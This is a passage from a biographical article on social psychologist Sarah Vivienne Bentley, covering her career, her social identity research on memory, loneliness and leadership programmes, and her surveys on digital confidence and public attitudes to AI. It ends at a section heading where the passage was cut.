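# Sarah Vivienne Bentley: career and research on social identity, responsible innovation and public relationships with AI

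## Education and career, from digital media to psychology and AI research

Sarah Vivienne Bentley is a social psychologist and a Research Fellow in the School of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science at the University of Queensland (UQ) in Brisbane, Australia. She studies how belonging to groups affects people's health, learning and work. More recently, she has also studied the public's relationship with new technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI). She received her doctorate in 2019, after nearly two decades in digital media and communications. She worked at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, before returning to UQ, where she had trained.

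Bentley's University of Queensland researcher profile, *Dr Sarah Bentley*, helps explain why a social psychologist would work in an engineering school. She writes that she looks for the "contextual drivers of human behaviour", and she includes the settings in which people interact with technology among those contexts. The applications she lists include social isolation, students' sense of belonging, and implicit social bias, which she wants to measure in both humans and AI. Nearly all of these interests draw on two bodies of ideas that she encountered about a decade apart.

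### The social identity approach and responsible innovation

The social identity approach is the theory in social psychology that people think and act partly as members of groups, and that these memberships also affect their health. For example, a football supporter says "we lost" and feels low for the rest of the evening, even though she did not play in the match and has never met most of the people in the stand. At work on Monday, she thinks of herself as an accountant and hardly thinks about the club. Psychologists in this tradition consider both identities to be her real self, and believe that the situation determines which is more prominent.

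In *Putting the student in context*, a thesis on how university students learn, Smyth cites two founding texts of the social identity approach. In the first, from 1986, Henri Tajfel and John Turner argued that people draw part of their sense of who they are from their groups, and so care how those groups compare with others. In the second, from 1987, Turner and four colleagues set out when a person thinks as "I" and when as "we". Researchers who use this approach ask which groups a lonely retiree or a failing student belongs to, or has lost, before they ask about personality. Bentley later applied the same approach to people who distrust or avoid digital technology.

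Responsible innovation is research and practice that examine the social and ethical effects of new science and technology while these can still be shaped. Brown (2024), writing for CSIRO, gives the example of a nutritious new food, which is no use if people won't eat it. Scientists who ask the public while the recipe is still open can change or drop it, rather than waste years of work on a product people refuse. According to Brown, researchers talk at length with the people who make, regulate and use a technology to find risks that standard assessments overlook. They also use surveys and interviews to build models that predict how people might respond, before anyone releases the technology.

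As the food example shows, asking people early can give them a say or help an organisation find out how to get a product accepted. CSIRO has claimed both benefits. In its factsheet *Responsible innovation* (2023), the agency promised people a voice in innovation from the start and warned that public trust breaks down when investment in science fails to produce "acceptable solutions". The two aims often coincide, but they conflict when people have considered a product and don't want it.

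### From multimedia to a doctorate

Bentley's first degree was a BA (Hons) in Communication Studies from the University of Westminster, in 1993. The dates of the following jobs come from *Dr Sarah Bentley*, her staff profile at the science agency CSIRO. From 1995 to 1998 she managed multimedia projects at Dorling Kindersley, a British publisher of illustrated reference books. From 1998 to 2002 she was interactive product manager at VideoNetworks, another UK company. She then worked in France as a freelance communication consultant until 2014.

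She received her second degree, a BSc (Hons) in Psychological Science, from the Open University in 2015. The university teaches mainly at a distance, so she may well have studied for the degree while still working in France, though CSIRO gives only the year of the award. She worked as a senior research assistant at the University of Melbourne from 2015 to 2019. Her doctorate at UQ overlapped with this post, as CSIRO dates several of her postgraduate prizes from 2015 onward.

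She wrote her thesis, *Learning from a social identity perspective* (2019), in UQ's School of Psychology, as a member of its Social Identity and Groups Network. Judging by its title, the thesis belongs to a line of research that other groups also pursue. In *Self, Social Identity & Education*, for instance, researchers at the Mavor Lab examine how students' ways of learning relate to their identification with a discipline, and how each changes the other over a course of study. On this view, a student who thinks of herself as a chemist may study chemistry differently from one who is merely enrolled in it. Bentley's earliest works on UQ's list for *Dr Sarah Bentley* date from 2017, well before she finished her thesis: two journal articles on the psychology of the self and a book chapter on how students come to identify as students.

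The thesis won a Dean's Award for Outstanding Research Higher Degree Theses at UQ. It was also nominated for the J. Richard Hackman Award, which goes to the dissertation that most advances the study of groups, though CSIRO doesn't record a win. The Society of Australasian Social Psychologists gave her an Outstanding Postgraduate Research Award. She later received a UQ Award for Excellence, which CSIRO dates to 2020–2022, for a project on well-being, engagement and research culture.

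### Fellowships at UQ

After her doctorate, Bentley stayed at UQ. She was an Australian Research Council (ARC) Laureate Postdoctoral Research Fellow from 2019 to 2021 and a Senior Research Fellow from 2020 to 2022, according to CSIRO, whose dates for the two posts overlap. She divided her time between the Social Identity and Groups Network and its sister team, SIGNify, where she worked on theory and experiments and on applying the results outside the university. She also worked as a leadership coach in 2021 and 2022.

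In these years she had funding for applied work well beyond the university. UQ lists three phases of an online leadership programme for the UK House of Commons, with grants running from 2020 to 2023, and a project with the University of Exeter on students' social connections and well-being. CSIRO also lists a British firefighters' charity and the Australian foreign affairs department, among others. One grant that has continued through all her changes of post is for an ARC Linkage project on hearing, social connection and well-being among ageing Australians. Linkage projects pair universities with outside partners, in this case the hearing-aid maker Sonova. UQ still lists the grant as current, with an end date of 2026.

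According to CSIRO's profile of Bentley, her experience of designing digital products before 2015 "went on to underpin" the research she led as a fellow at UQ. The profile's example is an online tool for measuring group processes and their effect on psychological functioning. She and her colleagues validated the tool, meaning that they checked whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. It is almost certainly the online version of social identity mapping, in which people draw a map of the groups they belong to. The profile also credits her with digital tools for teamwork, leadership and well-being.

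Her list of publications fits the claim in her staff profile, although such profiles present a career at its best and twelve years of consulting separate her product work from her psychology. One of the two 2017 articles presents an online method for running a classic memory experiment. The mapping tool followed in 2020, and an online activity for keeping people in touch during the COVID-19 pandemic followed in 2021. Many social psychologists moved their studies online in those years, so these publications are weak evidence of where her skills came from. They do show that she was building digital tools for research from the start, several years before she made digital technology itself her subject.

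### CSIRO, and back to UQ

Bentley changed employers when she changed subject, joining the Responsible Innovation Future Science Platform (the Platform), CSIRO's research programme on responsible innovation. The Platform's director, Justine Lacey, welcomed her in its July 2023 newsletter, CSIRO's *Issue 8* (2023), among highlights of the previous four months. Lacey introduced her as a researcher developing work on "social dynamics and generative AI", that is, on how people and groups take up systems that produce text or images on request. Bentley had therefore joined by the middle of 2023. Her last fellowship at UQ ended in 2022, but CSIRO does not give her starting date.

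At CSIRO, Bentley was a Research Scientist in Data61, the agency's digital and data science arm, and did her research under the Platform. Her byline on an article for The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, combines the two as "Responsible Innovation, Data61". Her co-author on that article, Claire Naughtin, a consultant in strategic foresight at Data61, was among her first collaborators at the agency. By July 2023 they had published a discussion of chatbots that "hallucinate", or state falsehoods as fluently as truths.

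Her CSIRO profile gives the project "Mapping the social dynamics of generative AI adoption and use" as an example of her work. The project summary opens with the premise that nobody can design or deploy AI ethically and inclusively without understanding the social dynamics that will shape its use. This premise expresses the social identity approach in the terms of responsible innovation. It needs evidence, and much of her work on AI since then has used surveys to gather some.

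Bentley has since returned to UQ. On her researcher profile, she writes that she is "now back at UQ within the School of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science". The profile is the most recent of four pages that give her position, and it includes papers from 2026 that the school's page had not yet listed. The school's page, *Dr Sarah Bentley* (University of Queensland), listed her as a Research Fellow in April 2026. The other two pages are out of date. CSIRO's website still listed her as a Research Scientist in March 2026, and her old UQ research group's page, also titled *Dr Sarah Bentley*, still gave that CSIRO position in May. The group's page describes her UQ fellowships in the past tense but lists publications from 2026 under her old CSIRO job title, presumably because the publication list updates automatically and the job title does not.

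Neither employer gives the date of the move or a reason for it. The Platform had ended, with a final newsletter, CSIRO's *Issue 12* (2025), in June of that year, but neither institution has published anything connecting the two events. A search link on her researcher profile reads "Professor Sarah Bentley", but the headings of that page and the school's page use "Dr", which is correct. The school lists her post as Research Fellow.

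### Publications and collaborators

In late November 2026 the University of Queensland counted 53 works by Bentley, published between 2017 and 2026. The school's list from April includes 48 of them, made up of 40 journal articles, five book chapters, two books and her doctoral thesis. The other five are journal articles from 2026, which brings the total to 45 articles. Most have several authors. Apart from the thesis, she is sole author of three works: a 2020 chapter on social isolation and two 2025 articles, one on social sustainability and the other on generative AI.

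Sarah Bentley often publishes with her middle name or its initial, which helps distinguish her from other researchers with the same name. Research Link Australia lists her as *Sarah Vivienne Bentley*, with the ORCID (a permanent researcher identifier) 0000-0002-7771-1631. The site carries a warning that its data may be old. Nearly all the research fields it assigns to her are in psychology and health, and none are in computing. This fairly reflects the bulk of her publications, although she works in a school of computer science.

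Bentley has two separate groups of co-authors, one from the University of Queensland (UQ) and one from CSIRO. None of the 53 works includes people from both groups, apart from Bentley herself. On UQ's April list of 48 works, Alexander Haslam is a co-author of 24, Catherine Haslam of 19, Jolanda Jetten of 17 and Tegan Cruwys of 15. Bentley has written with them mainly about groups, health and leadership. Katharine Greenaway is a co-author of only six, but these include both of the 2017 articles and the paper on online mapping. The CSIRO group is newer and smaller. Naughtin, Melanie McGrath and Jessica Irons worked with Bentley on digital technology and AI, and McGrath's own subject is trust between people and AI at work. Rod McCrea, who studies what the public expects of research organisations, is a co-author of the papers on responsible innovation, together with Emma Schleiger, Rebecca Coates,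 Elizabeth Hobman and Lacey in varying combinations. David Evans has written three papers with Bentley, all on AI. In 2025 and 2026, alongside the AI surveys, she was still publishing with the Haslams, on the mental health of construction workers and on detecting social connection from the data that people's devices record.

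## Experiments, measuring tools and trials on group membership

Bentley's earliest experiments build on the self-reference effect, the finding that people remember a word better after considering whether it describes them than after considering what it means. Psychologists first reported the effect in 1977 and have since used it to study depression, autism and cultural differences. Bentley was interested in what it might reveal about the line between self and other. Some earlier studies had found that people remember words about their mother nearly as well as words about themselves, as if a close relation were partly inside the self. The social identity approach suggests a similar effect for fellow members of a group.

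### An online memory experiment

Laboratory studies of the self-reference effect were mostly small, averaging 39 people, and relied heavily on university students. In *An online paradigm for exploring the self-reference effect* (2017), Bentley, Greenaway and Haslam moved the experiment to the web. In the standard version, participants see 30 adjectives on their own screens, one at a time, each below a yes-or-no question. Ten questions are about whether the word describes them, ten are about its meaning (for instance, whether "cowardly" means "bold"), and ten are about whether it is in capitals. Participants don't know that a memory test will follow.

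She then does five sums, which stop her from rehearsing the words, and gets two minutes to type as many of the adjectives as she can remember. The researchers calculate what share of the adjectives she recalled correctly came from each kind of question. They also made six versions of the list, pairing the same adjectives with different questions, so that an unusually memorable word would not always raise the score for the self.

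The team ran four studies with a total of 658 participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. In the first, participants set their own pace and spent about two seconds on each word. Words they had related to themselves made up 47% of those they recalled, against 36% for words they had judged by meaning. People tend to remember the beginning and end of any list, and when the researchers left out the first and last three words, the gap shrank to about five points and was no longer statistically significant. They suspected that participants were rushing, so in the second study they slowed each question to about five seconds. Words participants had related to themselves then made up 50% of those recalled, against 25% for words judged by meaning.

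The last two studies varied the memory test. In the third, half the participants took a recognition test, marking 60 words as old or new. The memory advantage for words people had related to themselves, compared with words they had judged for meaning, disappeared when words at the start and end of the list were excluded. Laboratory studies had found a similar reduction. In the laboratory, warning people about the test usually removes the effect because they rehearse all the words, but in the fourth study, which was online, the effect remained despite the warning. Bentley and colleagues suggest that their instructions may be responsible, as they had asked the forewarned participants not to write anything down.

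Across the four studies, the advantage of self over meaning was d = 0.63. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The effect was 0.65 in the laboratory. Online, it drops to 0.45 when the start and end of the list are left out, which is still a respectable effect.

The percentages don't show how few words people remembered. In the fourth study, participants who had no warning recalled an average of 3.4 words, not counting the ends of the list, so the self's advantage was roughly half a word per person. That is enough to compare large groups but is a very coarse measure of any one individual. The participants were also unsupervised, and the researchers had not matched the adjectives for how common they are.

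### Inclusion and the boundary between self and other

The same three researchers used the effect to study social inclusion in a second 2017 paper, "Cognition in context". They found that inclusion "attenuates the psychological boundary between self and other". According to a later paper, *The ownership memory self-reference effect shifts recognition criterion but not recognition sensitivity*, participants who experienced social exclusion showed the usual pattern, recognising more of the words they had related to themselves than of those they had related to someone else, while participants who experienced inclusion recognised about as many of each.

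In an invented example, each participant judges ten words about herself and ten about another person. An excluded participant later recalls eight of the words about herself and five of the others, so her self-reference effect is 8 − 5 = 3 words. An included participant recalls seven and six, so her effect is 7 − 6 = 1 word. Inclusion leaves total recall at 13 words but reduces the self-reference effect from three words to one, which is the sense in which the boundary "weakens". If the included participant had recalled equal numbers of each, her effect would have been zero, which is closer to what the real experiment found.

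Calling this gap a "boundary" is an interpretation. The gap can close because people remember information linked to others better or because they remember information linked to themselves worse, and only the first sounds like a boundary opening to someone else. The recognition test is a less likely explanation because the excluded participants still showed the self-reference effect, although Bentley's own online studies found that such a test can weaken it.

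Later research supports a narrower version of the idea. In *The impact of loneliness on the self-reference effect*, participants recognised 65% of words about themselves, 47% of words about a friend and 38% of words about a stranger. Lonely people still remembered words about themselves best, but remembered words about a friend no better than words about a stranger. Social connection therefore seems to matter for how people remember their friends. *Social Collaboration Does Not Shape the Effects Caused by Self‐Encoding* reports, as its title states, that working with others leaves the effect unchanged. This does not contradict Bentley's result, because sharing a task with someone is not the same as being accepted by them, but it does suggest that company alone is not enough to produce that result.

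### Social identity mapping

Memory tests give only indirect evidence of how people relate to others. In social identity mapping, researchers ask people to make a picture of their groups. Tegan Cruwys and colleagues, who published the procedure in 2016, described it as a way to represent and assess "subjective multiple group memberships". The memberships are subjective in that a payroll can show that someone belongs to a department, but only she can say whether she feels part of it.

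Bentley was first author of "Social identity mapping online", a seven-author paper on the online version of the tool, published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* in 2020. This is the clearest example of her leading work on a tool. She was also first author of a 2023 handbook chapter on mapping, according to the University of Queensland's publication list.

SIGN, UQ's Social Identity and Groups Network, also uses mapping in leadership training, where managers map how connected they and their teams are at work. As a research tool, a map has the limits of any self-report. If people with many groups on their maps are also healthier, the groups may have improved their health, or good health may have made it easier to join groups. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change people's involvement in groups and see whether their health changes.

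### Groups 4 Health

Groups 4 Health is a group therapy programme for loneliness. *Interventions for Students' Well-Being at the University of Helsinki (INSIGHT)* describes it as five 90-minute sessions. In the first, participants learn why groups matter for health, and in the second they explore the groups and networks they already have. They then work on strengthening the groups they value and plan how to join new ones. The last session covers difficulties and how to keep the groups going. The therapy group also gives participants somewhere to belong while they practise.

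*The connecting adolescents to reduce relapse (CARR) trial* describes an early pilot in which 81 people with loneliness and symptoms of depression or anxiety started the programme, 54 completed it and only 26 completed the six-month follow-up. Participants' mental health improved compared with a matched group, but the researchers had not assigned people to the two groups at random, so those who took the programme might have been readier to recover.

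A randomised trial deals with this problem by assigning participants to groups at random. The more hopeful or less ill participants can't choose the treatment, and the groups should start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. If one group then improves more, the treatment is the most likely reason, provided not too many people drop out.

Catherine Haslam and colleagues, including Bentley, published a trial of the Groups 4 Health programme in 2019. They assigned 120 adults either to the programme or to their usual treatment. According to the paper's title, the programme reduced loneliness and social anxiety. *A randomised feasibility trial comparing group and individual format GROUPS FOR HEALTH* gives the fall in loneliness as d = 1.04 with the programme and 0.33 with usual treatment. Each figure measures the change within one group, so the programme's extra benefit was roughly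 0.7. Without the usual-treatment group, the whole fall of 1.04 would have seemed to come from the programme.

The systematic review *Investigating the effectiveness of interventions intended to reduce loneliness using psychological strategies* counts this trial among the studies with the fewest methodological problems and rates its evidence as medium strength. The reviewers still had some concerns about bias. In the programme group, 36% of people dropped out, compared with 24% in the comparison group, and those who stayed may have been the ones the programme was helping. "Usual treatment" also varied widely, as some people received antidepressants or psychological therapy and others did not.

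The trial therefore supports the view that Groups 4 Health helps more than whatever care people were getting. It can't show that the work on social identity caused the benefit, because any friendly group that met five times might have helped too. The CARR paper sets out the plan for a later trial, which is a harder test because it compares the programme with an established treatment, cognitive behaviour therapy, in young people.

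Bentley worked on Groups 4 Health as a team member. She was the fourth of seven authors on the 2019 trial and did not co-write a 2016 paper that had already reported evidence for the programme. She was later first author of a chapter on using it with older people, and one of five authors of its facilitator guide and workbook, both published in 2025. She has also co-authored related studies on COVID-19, retirement and leaving elite sport.

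### The 5R leadership programme

The 5R programme applies the same theory to managers. It teaches them to build a shared sense of "us" in their teams, which its developers call identity leadership, whereas most leadership courses encourage people to see themselves as leaders. In the five modules, leaders learn why groups matter (Readying), map the groups in their team (Reflecting), discuss what those groups stand for (Representing), set goals together (Realizing) and plan how to keep the team working well (Reinforcing). They carry out the activities with their own staff between modules.

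Earlier workplace trials of the 5R course had no randomly assigned control group. The people who developed 5R had also usually taught it, and they had reason to want it to succeed. Haslam, Reutas and colleagues (2023), in *Developing engaged and ‘teamful’ leaders*, addressed both problems with an online version. Eight postgraduate psychology students ran the course after about 20 hours of training. The researchers randomly assigned 12 small cohorts, with 76 leaders in total, to one of three conditions. Some leaders took the modules with live online workshops, others worked through them alone, and the rest joined a waiting list.

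Leaders who took the course rated their knowledge of identity leadership at 5.59 out of 7 beforehand and 6.19 afterwards, while the average among those on the waiting list fell from 5.80 to 5.65. The course group's scores for "teamfulness" also rose, from 5.80 to 6.16, but the waiting list's barely changed. "Teamfulness" is the paper's term for a team that has clear goals, reflects on its work, includes everyone and lets people raise problems. Leaders' engagement with their teams rose slightly, while their identification with the wider organisation and their grasp of its goals did not change. The workshops had no clear advantage over the self-directed condition on any of these measures, but only nine people in that condition completed the final survey, too few to rule out an advantage.

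Only 43 of the 76 leaders completed that survey, fewer than the minimum of 52 the researchers calculated they needed. When they repeated the analysis assuming that everyone who dropped out had not changed, the gains were smaller but remained. This is reassuring, but it does not address another weakness. The researchers randomised cohorts but analysed the leaders as individuals, and people who attend the same workshops are likely to influence one another's answers.

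The more serious limitation is that the leaders assessed themselves, and nobody asked their teams to assess them. To check whether the course had simply made people rate everything higher, Haslam and colleagues included questions about wanting to be seen as "the leader". Those scores fell sharply among people who attended the workshops, which is evidence against a general rise in ratings. But the course teaches people to think "we" instead of "I", so people who had only learned which answers it favoured would also have scored lower on these questions.

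Comparing 5R with a waiting list also cannot show whether it works better than an ordinary leadership course of the same length. *Leading the way together*, a trial by another team, made a stronger comparison by testing a variant of 5R in older people's walking groups against a standard walking programme. Ratings of the leaders and of group cohesion improved more with the 5R variant, but well-being did not.

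S. Alexander Haslam and five others introduced the 5R leadership programme in 2017. Bentley was not among them, but by November 2018 she had co-authored a conference report on a trial of 5R in Mackay, Queensland, and she was the third of eight authors on the 2023 trial. The University of Queensland lists the programme's first two phases as ending in 2021 and its funding as ending in 2023, while CSIRO's profile of Bentley gives 2024 as the end of the funding. She also helped take 5R to the UK House of Commons as an online programme, and a further 2020 grant for training there came through the University of Exeter.

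These grants show that a parliament was willing to pay for the programme, but not that it worked there. The 2023 trial doesn't show that either, because about 70% of its participants led teams in construction and manufacturing.

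## Surveys and essays on how people relate to AI

Bentley's research on AI starts from digital exclusion, which means being unable to access, afford or effectively use digital services. In an article for The Conversation, republished by CSIRO, she and Naughtin wrote that almost a quarter of Australians were digitally excluded. The risk is highest for older people, First Nations peoples, and those who live in remote areas or have low incomes. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people without digital access could become isolated, have fewer job opportunities and miss vital health information.

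The "digital divide" originally meant the gap between people who had computers and the internet and people who didn't. In Bentley and Naughtin's account, a person with little access never becomes familiar with the technology, so she loses confidence, disengages, and eventually sees herself as someone who isn't "digitally capable". If that's right, giving her a free tablet at this stage may not achieve much, because the obstacle is now partly how she sees herself. Bentley wanted to know whether people carry that self-image over to AI.

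### Digital confidence and attitudes to AI

In *The digital divide in action*, Bentley, Naughtin, McGrath and colleagues (2024) surveyed 303 Australian adults online in late 2023. They first measured digital confidence, which combines people's awareness of digital technology, their familiarity with it and how competent they feel using it. Someone may know all about online banking, for example, and still not feel competent to use it.

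Women, older people, people on lower salaries and people with less digital access scored lower. The researchers then asked the same participants about their hopes, fears and expectations of AI. Participants who felt more digitally confident were more positive about AI.

Digital confidence is self-rated, so it doesn't measure whether someone can do a task. A woman who sets up all her neighbours' phones may call herself hopeless with computers. Bentley and Naughtin wanted to measure confidence because they think it affects whether people take part, whatever their skills. The British charity Good Things Foundation makes the same distinction in *The new digital divide*, which lists skills under "abilities" and confidence under "attitudes", next to motivation and trust. However, Bentley and Naughtin's respondents rated both their confidence and their views of AI in one questionnaire. Some people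 answer every question positively, which would create some of the link between the two.

The team also tested for moderation, which occurs when the strength of the link between two things depends on a third. They found that digital confidence moderated the link between people's experience of everyday AI and their general attitude to AI. A simple equation for this is:

attitude = a + b × experience + c × confidence + d × (experience × confidence)

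Each extra point of experience is associated with a change in attitude of b + d × confidence, so the change depends on how confident the person is unless d is zero.

In an invented example, a = 2, b = 0.1, c = 0.2 and d = 0.1, and people rate their experience of AI and their confidence from 1 to 5. For someone with the lowest confidence, 1, an experience rating of 2 gives an attitude of 2.6 and a rating of 4 gives 3.0, a difference of 0.4. For someone with the highest confidence, 5, the same two ratings give attitudes of 4.2 and 5.4, a difference of 1.2. The direction of this effect is also invented, since a negative d would make experience count for more among the less confident.

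Moderation is also hard to estimate precisely in a sample of this size. With 303 people, chance alone will produce a correlation stronger than about 0.11 in either direction once in twenty surveys, so the survey could detect a medium-sized correlation fairly reliably. Comparing the correlation in two halves of the sample is much less precise, because each half has only about 150 people and the uncertainty about the difference between the halves is roughly twice that for the whole-sample correlation. The finding that confident people like AI more therefore deserves more trust than the moderation result, at least until someone repeats the study with more people.

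### The argument for confidence as well as access

The two authors used the survey to argue publicly that inclusive AI requires improving people's confidence as well as their access to technology. They mention the risks of AI but are hopeful about what it could do for people whom technology has so far served badly. One of their examples is computer vision that tracks a tennis ball and turns its path into sound, so that blind spectators can follow a match. Another is using AI to analyse job advertisements and improve employment among First Nations people. People who have decided that technology isn't for them may never try such tools, even if they are free.

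The article doesn't explain how to raise people's confidence. Bentley's earlier research would suggest teaching people in groups they already belong to, though she and Naughtin don't propose this. Confidence does seem able to change. RMIT University's *Digital divide narrows but gaps remain for Australians as GenAI use surges* reports a rise of 8.7 points in skills and confidence on the Australian Digital Inclusion Index, which measures how people access and use digital technology. That figure combines the two, so it doesn't show whether people's confidence rose or only their skills.

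The Conversation article calls the 303 people a "representative selection" of Australian adults. The research paper's abstract calls them a diverse online community sample, which is a weaker claim because a diverse sample need not match the population's proportions or correct for the difference. Even a proportionate sample of 303 would include only about a dozen First Nations people, too few to say much about a group the article names as being at high risk.

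For comparison, Herrington, Biddle and colleagues surveyed 3,577 adults in October 2025 for *AI Adoption in Australia* (2026). The study was a partnership project between the Australian National University (ANU) and Google, which has a commercial interest in AI. They weighted the answers to match the adult population on age, sex, education and employment.

Weighting an online survey can't make up for the absence of people who are offline, and they matter most in a study of digital exclusion. The ANU team recruited through a company called the Online Research Unit, so their survey probably misses them too. Bentley's study probably leaves out the least confident Australians altogether. The link between confidence and attitudes may still hold among them, but a survey of people comfortable enough online to fill in questionnaires can't confirm it.

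### Does exclusion "spill over"?

Bentley and Naughtin warn that existing digital exclusion is likely to "spill over" into people's experiences with AI. Their survey found that people with low confidence tend to think less of AI. It measured both at a single time, so it does not establish the effect of confidence on opinion that "spill over" suggests.

The influence could run the other way. Someone who used to feel at ease online may start to doubt herself when a chatbot replaces her bank's helpline. Or a third factor may cause both. A person who enjoys gadgets will spend more time with them, which builds confidence, and will also look forward to the next one.

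The ANU survey offers some evidence on this third factor. Herrington and colleagues found that women were less positive than men about generative AI, and that people outside the capital cities were less positive than people in them. Both differences disappeared once the researchers controlled for people's general interest in new technology. Differences by age, education and language spoken at home remained.

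This result supports Bentley's argument but also complicates it. In a sample nearly twelve times the size of hers, people's general relationship with technology was again associated with their view of AI, and it even accounted for the difference between women and men. But the ANU researchers measured interest, which may be what makes people both confident and positive. If so, a course that raised confidence might not change attitudes to AI, because people can learn to use something without becoming interested in it.

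Women may also be more cautious because they see more danger. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) examines whether the gender gap in generative AI use is linked to differences in how men and women see its risks to society. The study uses UK government surveys of 9,172 adults in 2023 and 2024, and matches people on measured traits, such as age, to examine changes in digital literacy and perceived risk between the two years. Matching gives stronger evidence of causation than a single survey does, but weaker evidence than random assignment.

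The most direct test would be a randomised trial, like the one Bentley worked on for loneliness, of a course for people with low digital confidence. "Spill over" would be a fair description if the course raised their confidence and also improved their attitudes to AI and increased their use of it, but would look doubtful if only their confidence rose.

Even then, a more positive attitude to AI isn't obviously the right goal. People can have good reasons to dislike a technology, and a confident person may be better placed to see its faults. People can also like it in general but worry about particular uses. Herrington and colleagues found that 28.5% of Australians viewed generative AI negatively. Yet 79.4% were concerned about its use in politics, according to ANU's *Almost half of Australian adults have used Generative AI* (2026), a news release about the same survey. So at least half of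 adults must have been worried about AI in politics without viewing the technology negatively.

Bentley and Naughtin's argument is stronger if its aim is to let people choose. Someone who avoids a medical chatbot because she assumes she would make mistakes with it has had much less of a choice than someone who understands it and prefers to see a doctor. A single score for how positive people feel about AI can't show this difference.

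### Who notices AI in everyday life

AI awareness is how far a person recognises that the everyday technologies they use contain AI. People can hardly choose whether to use AI if they don't know they are using it. Someone may tell a pollster that they have never used AI, even though they follow an AI-assisted route to work, let their email program filter out junk and read an AI summary above their search results.

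"Seeing is believing", by Bentley and Evans, examines how AI awareness differs across society and how those differences relate to people's beliefs about AI, including their trust in it and their sense of control. The paper appeared online in 2025, and the University of Queensland lists it under the 2026 journal issue. It extends the earlier work on digital confidence, which included awareness of digital technology in its measure.

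The ANU survey gives a sense of how large such differences are. Herrington and colleagues asked all respondents whether they were aware of when they were interacting with generative AI inside another product, such as a search engine. Overall, 54.8% said yes, including 72.8% of those who had deliberately used generative AI and 37.8% of those who hadn't. Together, these figures mean that about a third of Australian adults have never deliberately used generative AI and don't report noticing it in other products.

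Awareness also varied with age and education, even after the researchers controlled for whether people had used generative AI. About 68% of adults under 35 said they were aware, compared with 49% of those aged 35 and over. The figure was 65% for people with a degree and 38% for people who had neither finished school nor gained another qualification. Older people were also among the low scorers in Bentley's survey of digital confidence.

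One problem with asking people whether they notice AI is that someone who always misses it in her search results can't know that she does, and may confidently answer yes. A better test would show people a list of familiar products and ask which contain AI, although researchers would have to keep updating the answers as companies added AI to more products.

It is also unclear how awareness of AI should affect trust in it. Someone who learns that AI has been sorting her email for years might be reassured that it has done no harm, or annoyed that nobody told her. The more common reaction probably depends on the product and on how people find out, so a survey link between awareness and trust wouldn't show that telling people about AI makes them trust it.

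### The technology acceptance model

In "Socio-contextual barriers in AI adoption", a 2026 paper in *Heliyon*, Bentley, Evans and McGrath examine awareness and perceptions within the technology acceptance model, a standard account of why people take up new tools. *Examining the association between AI-enhanced education and medical students’ self-directed learning* describes the basic version, in which the beliefs that a technology is useful and that it is easy to use affect whether a person intends to use it, and that intention affects whether they do.

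Suppose a hospital offers a nurse software that drafts her notes at the end of a shift. If she expects it to save her half an hour and be easy to learn, the model predicts that she will plan to use it and then probably will. If she thinks it would save time but finds the menus confusing, her intention will be weaker. Her beliefs matter even if they are wrong, so good software can fail because people expect it to be difficult.

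The model also allows for outside influences on the two beliefs, which social psychologists can help explain. Digital confidence is a likely one, because a person who doubts her ability will expect most new tools to be hard to use. Her colleagues' opinions could matter too. If everyone on the ward thinks the software is for managers, the nurse may decide before opening it that it isn't useful to people like her.

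AI awareness fits the model less easily. The model describes a person who knows a tool exists and is deciding whether to use it. This is usually true of chatbots, but when a company adds AI to a search engine, people start using it without intending to. They may become aware of the AI only after using it, and then accept or reject something they already have. A model of adoption needs to treat the two cases separately, or it will count many people as having adopted AI who never decided to.

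The ANU findings on deliberate use fit the model reasonably well. Herrington and colleagues asked people who had never used generative AI whether they expected to use it in the next 12 months. Of those who viewed it positively, 75.8% did, compared with 26.5% of those who viewed it negatively. Among people who had already used it, 72% agreed that it saved them time, and 52% of those in work said it improved how well they did their job. But people who expect to use generative AI may not do so, and those counted as having used it may include people who found it useless and gave up after one try.

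Overall, 48.6% of Australians in that survey had deliberately used generative AI at least once. In the Digital Inclusion Index, 46% had used it recently, according to ADM+S Centre's *Digital divide narrows but gaps remain for Australians as GenAI use surges* (2025). The two surveys asked slightly different questions, but their results suggest that about half the country had tried generative AI by late 2025.

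Many of the gaps in use resemble the gaps Bentley found in confidence. More than seven in ten people under 35 had used generative AI, but only 12.3% of those aged 75 and over had. It had been used by 53.2% of people in the capital cities and 39.5% elsewhere. Two-thirds of people with a degree had used it, compared with a quarter of those who hadn't finished school. The ANU team also found that 70.3% of managers and professionals had used it, compared with 51.8% of other workers.

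Gender is the exception. Women had lower digital confidence in Bentley's survey, and in the ANU survey they were less interested in new technology than men and less likely to say they understood generative AI. Yet they were just as likely to have used it. Lower confidence evidently doesn't always stop people from trying AI. It may affect how often they use it or what for, but asking whether someone has ever used it wouldn't measure either. The two surveys are also about two years apart, and people's habits changed a lot in that time. Only about a third of the users in the ANU survey, or about 16% of adults, said they had started two or more years earlier, so many of the people Bentley surveyed in late 2023 were probably giving opinions on something they had not yet tried.

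Majorities in the ANU survey said that a lack of training or skills, worries about privacy or a fear of relying on AI too much limited their use of it, so low confidence can't be the only barrier. A course could help with skills, but someone who doesn't want to give a company her data may already understand the technology well.

A finding from the Digital Inclusion Index suggests that using AI is not always a sign of inclusion. According to the ADM+S Centre, people in remote areas were twice as likely as people in cities to use AI chatbots for social connection or conversation. Chatbots may be a welcome new source of company for them, or they may have too little human company. Bentley's earlier research on loneliness raises the question of whether chatbots help them join groups or take the place of groups, which can't be determined from the number of users.

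### Other writing on AI

Bentley has also begun to study bias in AI systems. The University of Queensland lists a 2025 paper she wrote with Evans and Naughtin for *Scientific Reports* on the "bias blind spot", the tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself. Its title links social differences in this tendency to implicit social bias in humans and large language models, the systems behind chatbots. That year she also published "Knowing you know nothing in the age of generative AI" as sole author. Her university and CSIRO profiles contain no statement on AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, or on catastrophic risk from AI.

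## Surveys on what Australians expect of responsible science

While Bentley was surveying people about AI, she also worked with CSIRO colleagues on the broader question of what leads the public to trust scientists who are developing something new. The Platform had started this research before she joined.

### The Platform, from 2017 or 2019 to 2025

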